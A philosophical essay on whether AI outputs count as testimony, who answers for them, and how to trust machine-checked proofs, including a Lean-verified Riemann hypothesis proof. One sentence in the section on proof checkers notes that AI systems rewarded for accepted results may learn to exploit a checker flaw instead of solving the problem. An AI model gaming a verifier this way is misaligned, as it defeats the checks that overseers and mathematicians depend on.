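Others deny more than this. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that current models can't show the respect that speakers owe one another, and so can't regulate their speech as someone who understands truth must. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning depends on intentions that the models lack. If they are right, a chatbot's "yes" only looks like a word. The pharmacist could still use it if it appeared almost only when two medicines were safe to take together.

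### Something close to testimony

Christopher Green thinks that machine testimony is real testimony. He sees no reason to categorize two beliefs differently merely because one came from a machine, if they have the same content and standing, come from the same ability and feel the same to the believer. Billy Wheeler draws another argument from Lackey's own example of a creationist teacher who teaches evolution without believing it. Her pupils learn from her testimony, so a testifier need not believe what she says. Wheeler asks why an instrument, which doesn't believe anything either, could not testify too. The teacher, unlike an instrument, intends to inform her pupils, but Wheeler points out that people also learn from remarks they were never meant to hear.

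Wheeler also separates a speaker's duties from a hearer's. If Jim steals a diamond and Jill buys it without asking questions, both have done wrong, but they have broken different rules. If Jim deceived Jill about where the diamond came from, she might have broken none. Similarly, a hearer's belief may be justified or unjustified whether or not the source was obliged to tell the truth.

Wheeler and Philip Nickel suggest that a machine can assert something only if it is capable of insincerity. This is less far-fetched than it sounds. When an automated voice tells callers that they are third in line, the number may be one that the designers chose to keep them from hanging up. Freiman and Miller think the requirement is too strict, because the same gate announcement would be an assertion when an airport employee made it and not when a computer did. They prefer to speak of "quasi-testimony". A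 machine's linguistic output is quasi-testimony in a given context if and only if:

- designers built the machine to produce the output in a way that people experience as sufficiently like testimony, and
- the output conforms to an epistemic norm that depends on, or is sufficiently similar to, the norm for human testimony in that context.

They also listed the ways machines still differed from human speakers. One was that computers could not easily switch to contexts their programmers had not planned for, which is no longer true of chatbots. Another was that a machine has no moral worth, and better software does not change that.

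Freiman later defined "AI-testimony" for chatbots. An AI system must generate the claim, an algorithm must deliver it without direct human involvement, and receiving it must feel much like receiving it from a person. A defibrillator's recorded instructions don't qualify, and neither does your brother's text message when a phone reads it aloud. Freiman leaves responsibility with the "many hands" that built and run the system, rather than the chatbot, and doesn't say how they should divide it.

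*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that it would be inconsistent to refuse to evaluate what AI systems say on certain subjects, such as their own inner states, given how people already treat AI outputs. People who base decisions on these outputs have already given them some standing, and people who challenge them and expect corrections are treating them as assertions.

Basing decisions on a source shows very little about whether it can testify, since people also base decisions on thermometers. A user can challenge a chatbot without the chatbot taking on any obligation, although challenging a source seems more significant than relying on it, because nobody argues with a thermometer. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes the user as attributing a commitment to a system that doesn't take part in the exchange of reasons. The user is rather like someone playing chess against herself,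 following the rules for both sides.

A language model has one connection with testimony that a thermometer lacks, because it learned from sentences that people once vouched for. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) holds that this history supports an output only if the corrections people made survived both text selection and training. The paper predicts that models will preserve the general patterns of a practice better than they preserve sources and defeaters. For example, a model might reproduce the usual wording of a drug warning but lose the later notice that withdrew it.

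### Taking an answer at face value

Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, shifts attention from the machine to its user. You treat a source as a testifier when you simply believe what it says, and as an instrument when you use what it says as a clue to something else, even if the source is a person.

Suppose you keep your clock ten minutes fast so that you won't be late. It shows 1:55, and you conclude that it is 1:45. The clock is always wrong, so it isn't reliable in the ordinary sense, but it is stable, meaning that what it shows varies with the real time in a constant way. To learn from it, you need good grounds for believing it is stable, and you need a reliable way to work out the time from what it shows. Iizuka imagines a man who sees all colours reversed and says the sky is yellow. A researcher who has studied him can likewise conclude that the sky is blue.

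People use chatbots in this way too. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often translated "defeat", in its philosophical sense, with a Japanese word for losing a battle or a lawsuit. Someone who knows about this error can correct the word and get a good translation, even though ChatGPT is an unreliable translator.

Even users who either believe an AI's answer or ignore it can be right more often than the AI. Iizuka imagines an AI that is right 60 percent of the time and a user who judges its answers correctly 90 percent of the time, whether they are true or false. Out of 100 answers, the user will believe 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones, so 54 of the user's 58 new beliefs, or about 93 percent, will be true. The example assumes a very discerning user, and Iizuka admits that nobody yet knows whether people can filter AI answers this well.

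Iizuka's distinction helps explain what a user needs in order to be justified. The pharmacist can sensibly discount one of her program's warnings if she knows that it flags every drug in that family, harmful or not, but she couldn't do so without knowing something about how the program behaves. The distinction doesn't settle who is responsible if the program is wrong, because she may take its "yes" at face value, as she would a colleague's, without having a colleague to complain to.

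### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, think that this lack of a responsible speaker affects whether a machine's output can justify a belief at all. They build on the work of the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who understands assertion as a commitment. Someone who says that a wire is pure copper ought to agree that it conducts electricity, deny that it is aluminium, and be ready to give reasons if anyone disputes the claim. The commitment also extends to action. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old confidently announces that the house is on fire but doesn't grasp what the words mean, because the child has no idea that a fire is a reason to grab a favourite toy and run.

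Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. To assert something is to act, and the speaker thereby takes on a commitment to defend it with reasons.
2. Only a being that others can hold responsible for its actions can take on such a commitment.
3. Nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for its outputs.
4. So machines do not assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
5. An output that nobody asserts gives no one a reason for belief by itself.
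6. So a machine's output can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

Sparrow and Flenady support the third step by arguing that holding someone responsible involves being able to tell whether they feel remorse, which we do partly from their face and voice. A machine has no face or body of the right kind. They acknowledge that this is controversial, but say the argument works for anyone who denies that machines are moral agents, whatever their reason.

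The second step is open to question. A four-year-old who reports that the dog has got out seems to have told her father something, though few people would hold her fully responsible for what she does. Sparrow and Flenady also note that ChatGPT can report that red things aren't green but can't stop at a red light. This support for their view is weak because a driverless car does stop at red lights. They would have to rely on the other half of their point, that nobody can hold the machine responsible if it fails to stop.

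### What a thermometer shows

The most serious problem is the inference that, because a machine has asserted nothing, its output gives no reason for belief. Sam's thermometer asserts nothing, yet its reading gives him an excellent reason to think his daughter has a fever. Tree rings are an even clearer case, since nobody designed them or vouches for them. A forester who counts eighty rings in a stump still has good reason to believe the tree was about eighty years old.

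Brandom himself allows for reasons of this kind. He imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot doesn't understand what it is saying, and Brandom compares it to a measuring instrument. But he grants that anyone who hears the squawk may infer that something red is nearby, because squawks and red things reliably go together. Sparrow and Flenady discuss this passage and liken AI outputs to the squawks. They even accept that a person may watch a machine's outputs over time, conclude that the outputs track something, and form beliefs on that basis, with that person bearing the responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a human vouches for the machine.

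They could reply that Sam meets their condition because he accepts responsibility when he relies on the thermometer. But then the forester also meets it just by forming a belief carefully, so the condition is no longer specific to machines.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. When a colleague says that two medicines are safe together, the pharmacist can accept her claim and refer anyone who disputes it back to her. When the program returns "yes", the pharmacist's reason for believing it is that this program rarely returns "yes" for unsafe combinations, and she has to defend that reason herself or find somebody who can. Sparrow and Flenady use a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell to argue that answering only "the machine said so" offers an excuse rather than a justification.

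A colleague's word also supports more conclusions than a program's output. If she says that the medicines are safe together, she is committed to saying that the patient may swallow them at the same time. The program's record may cover only the question its makers tested, perhaps whether people who took both drugs on the same day ended up in hospital. So there is a testimony gap in who answers for a claim and how far one can extend it, but the pharmacist still has evidence.

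### Vouching for a machine

Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook the gap because somebody, perhaps a designer, manufacturer or regulator, has usually vouched for a machine before anyone else relies on it. In the pharmacist's case, her hospital's committee vouched for it.

A voucher usually needs some way to tell whether the machine is working properly, but doesn't need a complete explanation of how it works. Having watched it perform reliably over time may be enough, if her peers think she has a record of sound judgment. This resembles the strong reading, except that other people hold the favourable belief about her judgment. Brandom makes a similar point about chess. I may consider myself a good player, but whether I have that status depends on players whom I recognize as good.

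On this account, the committee's members don't have to certify themselves before they approve a program, but somebody else must have reason to respect their judgment. The same question then arises about those people's judgment. Sparrow and Flenady accept that some circularity is inevitable and compare the arrangement to common law, in which earlier decisions constrain a judge's ruling and later judges may overturn it. The community can likewise withdraw its permission to rely on a machine. Sparrow and Flenady also don't leave everything to technical experts. Engineers might testify that a predictive policing program is working reliably, but that wouldn't settle whether police should arrest people from an over-policed minority based on its outputs.

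In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr doubts that a chatbot's maker or owner can take on the responsibility a human speaker would have, because speakers owe their commitments to particular hearers. Suppose a chatbot tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at eight, but that is the starting time in Hong Kong. A friend who made this mistake would owe the user an apology, but the company behind the chatbot never told the user anything about the film. Löhr concludes that we must either deny that chatbots really speak or broaden our notion of responsibility to include them, and he prefers to broaden it.

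The company might still owe the user something for selling a product that mixes up time zones, just as a manufacturer owes Sam a working thermometer. Löhr is right that this obligation is different from the friend's. But holding the chatbot responsible wouldn't pay for the wasted ticket, and it could stop people from looking for someone who can.

### What checking can be asked of the user

Whoever else is responsible, the pharmacist has some duty to be careful. Neil Levy argues that this duty has limits when the source is a person. In *In Trust We Trust* (2022), he discusses an anonymous Twitter user who claimed to be an anthropology professor at Arizona State University. In July 2020, the neuroscientist BethAnn McLaughlin announced that the professor had died of COVID-19, and soon admitted that she had invented her. Some of the people she had fooled said that they should have known. The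 professor's posts had used stock photographs, for example, and had asked for donations to McLaughlin's account.

Levy thinks they had behaved responsibly. A vulnerable person hiding her identity might have done all the same things, and the clues looked suspicious only to someone who was already suspicious. He distinguishes implicit vigilance, the unconscious monitoring that Fricker described, from explicit vigilance, which is deliberate checking. He thinks people should normally rely on the implicit kind until they notice something wrong. People who are deliberately suspicious tend to count ambiguous evidence against the other person until they no longer trust her. Checking also takes too much time. A scientist who did nothing else could check only a tiny fraction of the work she relies on, and she may use models that no one can verify.

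The pharmacist is also short of time, but Levy's worry about destroying trust hardly applies to her program. If you install cameras to watch a friend babysit, she can fairly complain that you don't trust her, but nobody can make that complaint when a pharmacist tests a program on twenty pairs of drugs whose effects she knows. Iizuka similarly notes that you can ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly with slight changes, which would be rude to do to a person, and that its many users can tell one another about its quirks. It therefore seems reasonable to expect people to check machines more than they check each other.

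Levy's defence of default trust also assumes that the unconscious alarms usually work, but they may not with AI. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites research suggesting that people take fluent, confident wording as a sign of credibility even when it is unrelated to accuracy. If a chatbot sounds equally sure of everything, a user's not noticing anything odd is poor evidence that it was right.

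Karnatak and colleagues therefore ask what a system must provide before a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output. Besides accuracy, they require three things:

- **Humility:** the system tells users about its limits in a form they can act on, and doesn't drop the warning when they ask it to confirm an answer.
- **Access:** users can inspect the basis of an output and contest it.
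- **Resistance to epistemic injustice:** the system doesn't discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are.

A system has to meet all three. Providing citations is not enough for access. Karnatak and colleagues discuss a test in which three legal research tools gave hallucinated answers to between 17 and 33 percent of queries. Some of these answers cited real sources that didn't support the point. A quick search can show a lawyer that a case doesn't exist, but she has to read a real case to find out that it has been misapplied.

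The third requirement affects what different users can learn, though it may seem out of place in a theory of justified reliance. The benchmark IatroBench gave models the same clinical facts, sometimes in a patient's question and sometimes in a physician's. The models gave fuller guidance when the question seemed to come from a physician. A patient who relies on the less complete answer may not know that anything is missing.

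Karnatak and colleagues also distinguish three ways of deferring to a system. Users may defer because it is easiest, because the system shows good signs of reliability, or because it shows misleading ones. They consider misleading signs especially damaging because even users who examine them carefully can be taken in. Telling such users to be more careful would not help much. These users still meet the middle reading, since they have no reason to doubt their own judgment, and the fault lies in what the system showed them.

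### Responsibility without the competence to check

Even with unlimited time, the pharmacist may be unable to tell whether the program's answer is correct. Sparrow and Flenady warn that it can be unjust to hold people responsible for outputs they could not stand behind, for instance because they don't know how the machine arrived at them. Karnatak and colleagues add that checking is harder for some professionals than for others, because they differ in time, expertise and access to good databases. A pharmacist working alone at night has far fewer resources than one in a large teaching hospital.

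Freiman and Miller describe a Constable Azoulay, who asks a paperboy how his wife is. The paperboy and two neighbours pass the question along to her flat, and her answer comes back the same way. If the constable objects that she was ill that morning, the paperboy can fairly say he is only passing on what he was told. The paperboy is responsible for delivering the message accurately, but not for its truth.

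If the pharmacist tells the patient, "The program finds no problem with these two," she is only passing on what she was given, like the paperboy. If she says instead, "These are safe together," she makes the claim her own. The patient then has ordinary human testimony and someone to answer for it, but the gap has closed only because she took on that responsibility. She shouldn't do that unless she can defend the claim or knows who can, and the rules of her profession may require more of her.

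Even as a messenger, she has duties she is competent to carry out. She can enter the right names and notice when the program warns that a drug is missing from its database. She can also recognize when a question is beyond her and ask someone else, which takes far less knowledge than answering it.

None of this requires her to believe beforehand that she is a good judge of programs. If she makes the claim her own, she must be ready to answer challenges to it. Someone may point out that she recommended two programs her hospital later withdrew, and she needs an answer to that, as the middle reading says. But people can accept responsibility while doubting their own judgment. A junior pharmacist on her first night shift may do so, and her doubts may lead her to telephone a senior colleague.

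That only helps if there is someone better to ask. According to Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, scientists may usually rely on an instrument they don't understand as long as someone they can trust understands how it works and takes responsibility for it. Some AI systems are too opaque for this arrangement to work.

Koskinen considers several solutions and finds that none fits easily with the accepted view that science depends on trust between responsible people. One treats a scientist and an AI system as a single extended agent, with the scientist responsible for the whole. The scientist would then have to answer for a process that she can't inspect and that no colleague can explain to her. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set aside whether AI systems have beliefs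 and instead ask for demonstrated competence, outputs that others can test, and good epistemic conduct. They also worry that critical review by humans may become obsolete as AI systems produce more of our knowledge.

Sparrow and Flenady would allow a person of sound judgment to vouch for an opaque machine after watching it perform reliably for long enough. This is plausible for a drug program, because doctors can compare its answers with what later happens to patients. It is much less plausible for a machine that answers questions nobody can settle any other way.

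## Computer proofs that no person can check

Mathematicians have accepted an answer of this kind since 1977, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof of the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Appel and Haken argued that the smallest map needing a fifth colour, if there were one, would have to contain at least one of 1,834 particular arrangements of neighbouring regions. They then used a computer to show that none of these could occur in such a map. The computer ran for more than a month, and nobody could follow the whole calculation. Decades later, there was still no proof that a person could check without a computer.

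A pharmacist expects to depend on other people's evidence, but a mathematical proof is supposed to let each reader see for herself that the theorem is true. People who believe the four-colour theorem seem to trust a computer's output instead.

### An experiment or a piece of reasoning?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that belief in the four-color theorem depends on a premise about computers. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, state it as "Carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims." Pure reasoning can't establish that they do, because that depends on how computers behave. Tymoczko concluded that we know the theorem, but only empirically, as we know the result of an experiment. Philosophers had usually thought that mathematical knowledge was a priori, meaning justified by reason alone. Michael Detlefsen and Mark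 Luker agreed that the theorem was known empirically but didn't think this was new, since they thought mathematics had always been partly empirical.

Tyler Burge replied in 1998 by comparing the computer to memory. Halfway through a long proof, a mathematician needs a lemma, a smaller result used along the way. She remembers proving it and carries on, relying on the reasoning she remembers without first testing her memory. She also doesn't argue that she remembers proving the lemma, that her memory is usually right, and that the lemma is therefore probably true. If mathematicians argued like that, their papers would include claims about their memories. If she later discovers that she misremembered, she loses her justification, but she didn't have to rule that out in advance.

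Burge calls memory a resource for rationality, and says such resources "are, other things equal, to be believed". Eyesight is another when someone uses it to read their notes. A thermometer is not, because trusting one goes beyond reasoning. Burge classes Appel and Haken's computer with memory, because it used a method that they understood and could have applied themselves with enough time and patience. Duede and Davey call such a program "mathematically transparent". At any moment, its programmers could in principle say which configuration it was checking and what stage the check had reached. On this view, Appel and Haken inferred the result from reasoning that the computer did for them, and their argument contains no premise about computers.

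This makes trust in the machine an extension of self-trust. Appel and Haken already relied on their own way of checking a configuration, and the computer applied it to more cases than they could. This shared method is also a more useful similarity than the ones Foley and Zagzebski appealed to, because following the same valid method explains why someone is reliable. Fricker objected that belonging to the same species doesn't explain this. However, Burge's mathematician may rely on her memory without any opinion of how good it is. If trust in the computer extends that kind of self-trust, it doesn't require a favourable opinion of oneself either.

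### How far a program resembles a memory

One weakness of the comparison is that a mathematician has to find out what a program does. Suppose she walks into an empty office and sees "all 1,834 configurations pass" on a screen. She can't tell from the sentence whether the computer ran Appel and Haken's program, which does reasoning she could have done herself, or a student's program that does no reasoning and prints the sentence whatever happens. Burge's Acceptance Principle might still give her some right to believe the sentence, but she would be taking somebody's word for it rather than relying on her own reasoning.

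The program is like a page of a mathematician's old notes. A line reading "Lemma 4: done" is much more useful to her if she knows she wrote it after proving the lemma than if she found it in a library book.

Duede and Davey accept that people had to test Appel and Haken's computer and program to establish that they worked. But they say the tests showed only that the machine could do its users' reasoning for them, and that this reasoning is what justifies belief in the theorem. Burge had made a similar point about the eyesight needed to read a proof.

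But suppose Appel and Haken had learned that an assistant invented all the test results. They would have had no evidence of a fault in the program, but they should have stopped relying on it until somebody had tested it properly. Memory is different, because the mathematician never needed tests of her memory. Burge's defenders can answer that the news about the assistant is a defeater, and that a defeater can concern something that was never part of the justification. For example, evidence that she has been hallucinating would undermine a proof she read on paper, even though no step of the proof is about her eyes.

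That answer may save the claim that Appel and Haken's knowledge was a priori. It doesn't help the person in the empty office, who needs a positive reason to think that the program does her kind of reasoning. That reason is about the program, not her own trustworthiness, so the strong reading still doesn't follow.

Unlike Appel and Haken, most people who believe the four-colour theorem have never seen the program, so it isn't transparent to them. They believe the theorem because mathematicians say that someone has proved it.

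### When the machine's reasoning is opaque

Burge saw that his reply had limits. He imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. If the genius has been right often enough, that record gives us good inductive grounds for believing the next result. But we can't treat the genius's reasoning as our own, because we don't know what it is.

Duede and Davey think that neural networks are in the same position. In the philosopher Kathleen Creel's terms, which they use, a system is algorithmically transparent if people understand the procedure it follows, and structurally transparent if they can see how its code carries out that procedure. Appel and Haken's program was both. The method for training a neural network is also both, and students often write their own versions of it. But the trained network is usually neither. Although people can print out the numbers inside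 it, they generally can't say what procedure those numbers implement.

Duede and Davey simplify the 1977 task to checking whether each of 1,834 graphs can be coloured with four colours. (A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and joined points must differ in colour.) They imagine a network that has learned from examples to tell which graphs can be coloured this way. It has never made a mistake in testing, and it now classifies all 1,834 as colourable. Duede and Davey say that this gives a mathematician a strong inductive reason to believe the theorem but not a priori knowledge of it, since she has no idea how the network reached its answers.

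Even an excellent record leaves substantial doubt, because a single error would ruin the proof. If the network is wrong about one graph in 10,000, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among the 1,834 graphs is 1 − 0.9999^1834, or about 17 percent.

An opaque system can still produce results that people can check. In one of Duede and Davey's examples, researchers used a language model to search for large "cap sets", which are collections of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three different points adding up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. For points with eight coordinates, the largest known set had 496 members, and the search found one with 512. Any two points determine the third that would break the rule, so people can check the set by going through its 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, without knowing how the model found it. A person could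 do this by hand, though most would write a short program.

Duede and Davey extend this idea to proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Suppose an opaque system writes out a proof in a formal language, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. People can then write a separate program, a proof-checker, to confirm that the proof starts from accepted axioms and that each step obeys a rule. The checker can be transparent even though the system that found the proof is not. At any moment, someone who understands the checker could say, for example, that it is on step 15,435 and is checking an inference from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Duede and Davey conclude that Burge's reply applies again, this time to the checker. If the system outputs a claim to have a proof but can't produce one, we again have to rely on its track record.

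In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem that a general-purpose proof-checker could verify from beginning to end, so people no longer had to trust a program written specially for the theorem.

### Seventeen million lines

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. The function's inputs are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½.

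On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

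Claude is in the position of Burge's genius, but nobody had to rely on its record. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) It gives four grounds: the formal statement of the hypothesis is right, the code compiles without errors, it proves exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers had accepted the proof.

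According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, two files contain everything that Alpöge claims to have proved, and the other 175,185 contain the argument. People can leave the argument to the proof checkers, but someone has to judge whether the claim matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis and whether the checkers could accept an invalid proof.

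### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis is two lines long. In words, every complex number *s* at which the zeta function is zero has real part ½, unless *s* is 1 or is −2(*n* + 1) for some natural number *n*.

A reader has to know that natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so that −2(*n* + 1) gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. If they started at 1, the list would begin at −4 and the definition would not exclude −2, where the function is zero but the real part isn't ½. The resulting statement would be false. The reader may also wonder why the definition excludes 1. Mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one. Excluding 1 keeps that convention from affecting the hypothesis.

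The definition also uses the name "riemannZeta", which has its own definition elsewhere. If someone had given that name to a function that is never zero, the "hypothesis" would be trivially true. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns about this sort of mistake. Anyone can write a complicated statement and call it "TheRiemannHypothesis", or redefine the ordinary numbers so that a statement only looks like a famous theorem. A checker would accept a valid proof of either statement.

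This case had good safeguards. Loeffler and Stoll described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. They had also used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classic result about prime numbers, which would have been difficult if their definitions were badly wrong. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved that statement and not a similar one.

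Without such safeguards, readers can easily misjudge what a computer has checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warned that readers need to run some tests before drawing conclusions from AI-written code. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 of the results have Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code proved more than that, so a reader who concludes from the checked code that Lean has confirmed the conjecture has made the mistake herself.

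Code can be a good reason to believe a theorem but a poor reason to believe a particular step in the accompanying paper. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came as both a paper and Lean code. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

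### Whether the checkers can be fooled

A small part of Lean called the kernel checks proofs. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false proof through. Such a flaw is a bigger worry when an AI writes the proof. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding them for getting results accepted, and a system trained this way may learn to exploit a flaw instead of solving the problem.

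One protection is to use several kernels written by different people in different languages. The Lean Kernel Arena compares many of them, including one written in TeX, a language for typesetting documents. Two of the checkers in the Riemann case, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. Mathematicians already rely on set theory, so this adds little to what they assume. But a formal proof about a checker also needs checking, and, as with Alston's chain of cameras, someone eventually has to read the last result.

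Interpreting the checkers' output took some skill. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged the checks he ran at MIT. Older versions of two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, stopped without approving the proof because they couldn't handle one kind of definition it used. Sutherland recorded that they had "declined" it. A newer version of con-leche accepted the whole proof in a little over three minutes. Another checker ran out of its allotted steps on five of the 175,187 files, and passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. It was reasonable to treat these failures as harmless, since a checker that stops early hasn't found a mistake. But Sutherland had to know the difference between "declined" and "rejected", much as the pharmacist had to know the difference between "safe together" and "no entry found".

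Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool based on the same family of AI models that helped find the proof. This would be worrying if the tool's report were the only evidence, but he published the files and instructions so that anyone could repeat the checks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo replicated the checks and found no errors.

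Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. This fairly describes the risk of an error in the proof's steps. If a definition were wrong, though, adding more checkers would not help, because they would all check a proof of the same wrong statement.

### What a number theorist needs to know about herself

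Most number theorists have not read the code of a Lean kernel, so these proof checkers are not transparent to them in Duede and Davey's sense. Someone who wrote a checker may be able to treat its work as her own reasoning. Everyone else relies on her and her colleagues, and on the fact that people who wanted to find a mistake did not find one.

A number theorist can still read the two-line definition herself. But suppose that last month she told her department that Lean had confirmed Lech's conjecture, and then had to retract the claim. She now has a reason to doubt how well she reads formal statements. On the middle reading, she shouldn't rely on her own interpretation of the definition until she has dealt with that doubt. On the strong reading, she would need a justified belief in her own skill even if she hadn't made that mistake.

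She can also test the definition itself, rather than her ability to read Lean. Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that the zeta function at 2 equals π²/6. If she can get Lean to prove this about "riemannZeta", she has some evidence that the name refers to the right function. A wrong function could agree with the right one at 2 and differ elsewhere, so she should try other known results too. Each one that Lean proves gives her more reason to accept the definition and makes her less dependent on her skill at reading Lean.

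## Thought experiments about implants, gauges and self-doubt

Lehrer invented Mr Truetemp to argue against reliabilism. An experimental surgeon operating on Truetemp's brain has implanted a small device, with a sensor no bigger than a pinhead on his scalp. The device measures the temperature very accurately and makes him think of the result. Truetemp doesn't know it is there. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts these thoughts without reflection. Unlike the number theorist, who can test a definition against results she already knows, he never looks at a thermometer. One day he correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees.

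Lehrer holds that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature. His belief is true and comes from a very reliable process, so anyone who thinks that's enough for knowledge has to say that he does know. Mattey (2002), in *Externalism and the Truth Connection*, compares the case with another of Lehrer's, in which a diamond-sorter can reliably tell real diamonds from fakes but doesn't recognize that she can. According to Lehrer, Truetemp and the sorter both have correct information but can't tell that it is correct.

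A reliabilist can disagree with Lehrer. Mattey suggests Truetemp has what Sosa calls animal knowledge, "though of a peculiarly bionic sort", and lacks only the reflective kind that interests Lehrer.

Other reliabilists can accept Lehrer's verdict and explain it differently. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* sets out a common version of the theory, which also requires that the believer have no defeater. Truetemp probably has one, because adults know that people can't normally feel the difference between 103 and 104 degrees. A man who finds exact temperatures coming into his head therefore has reason to distrust them, much as BonJour's clairvoyant did. If that is why he lacks knowledge, the case supports the middle reading at most.

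To test the strong reading, we need a version of the Truetemp case without the defeater. Suppose surgeons on an island have fitted the device to every newborn for centuries. A three-year-old there thinks, correctly, that it is 71 degrees. She has no opinion about her own reliability and has not yet noticed that everyone around her agrees about the temperature. It is much harder to deny that she knows the temperature than to deny that Truetemp does. She seems no worse off than someone who knows where his left hand is in a dark room and has never wondered how he knows. The original story may be persuasive largely because Truetemp's thoughts ought to seem strange to him.

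### What other people say about Truetemp

Philosophers have tended to assume that readers will share Lehrer's verdict. In 2008 Swain and colleagues gave undergraduates a simpler version of the Truetemp case, in which a falling rock rewires the brain of a man called Charles. The students rated their agreement that Charles knows it is 71 degrees, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 2.8 among those who read this story first. It was 2.4 among those who had just read about a chemistry professor who learns from a leading journal that two disinfectants make a poisonous gas, and 3.2 among those who had just read about a man who guesses a coin toss on a "special feeling". Swain and colleagues concluded that opinions about Truetemp were too unstable to count as evidence against reliabilism.

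*The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports failed attempts to repeat this result. Three larger online experiments, which left out people with philosophy degrees, also gave it little support:

| Story and form of answer | Truetemp story alone | After the professor or another clear case of knowledge | After the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rock, 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
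| Falling rock, yes or no | 39% yes | 41% yes | 57% yes |
| Lehrer's surgeon, yes or no | 61% yes | 65% yes | 68% yes |

Only the coin toss in the middle row made a large difference, and the coin toss made no clear difference in the other two experiments. So the order of the stories probably matters less than Swain and colleagues thought. The form of the question may matter more. Among people who read the falling-rock story on its own, those who used the five-point scale leaned towards agreement, while most of those who had to choose between yes and no chose no.

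The bottom row is the most awkward for Lehrer, because most people who read a description very close to his own said that the man knows the temperature. He could answer that they were using "know" in the undemanding sense he has always allowed, and that nobody asked them whether the man could recognize his information as correct. But if he says that, Truetemp is no longer a counterexample to reliabilism about ordinary knowledge.

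### A driver checks her fuel gauge against itself

Jonathan Vogel's driver, Roxanne, does test her instrument, in a way that cannot work. She relies on her car's fuel gauge without having found out whether it is reliable. In fact it is, but as Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, describes her, she has no justification for believing so and none for believing otherwise. In 2000 Vogel used her to argue against reliabilism. She reasons as follows:

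1. On the first day the gauge reads "full", and she believes that the tank is full. Her belief comes from a reliable gauge, so a reliabilist counts it as justified.
2. She also believes that the gauge reads "full", because she can see it.
3. She puts the two beliefs together and concludes that the gauge is right today.
4. She does the same on the second day, when it reads "¼", and on eight more days after that.
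5. She now has a record of ten correct readings out of ten, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Something has clearly gone wrong, since Roxanne has never put a dipstick in the tank or noticed how far she could drive before the engine stopped. If the needle had been stuck at "full", she would still have counted ten correct readings. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation, because it could only come out in the gauge's favour. The clause about defeaters doesn't rule this out, since she has no reason to doubt the gauge.

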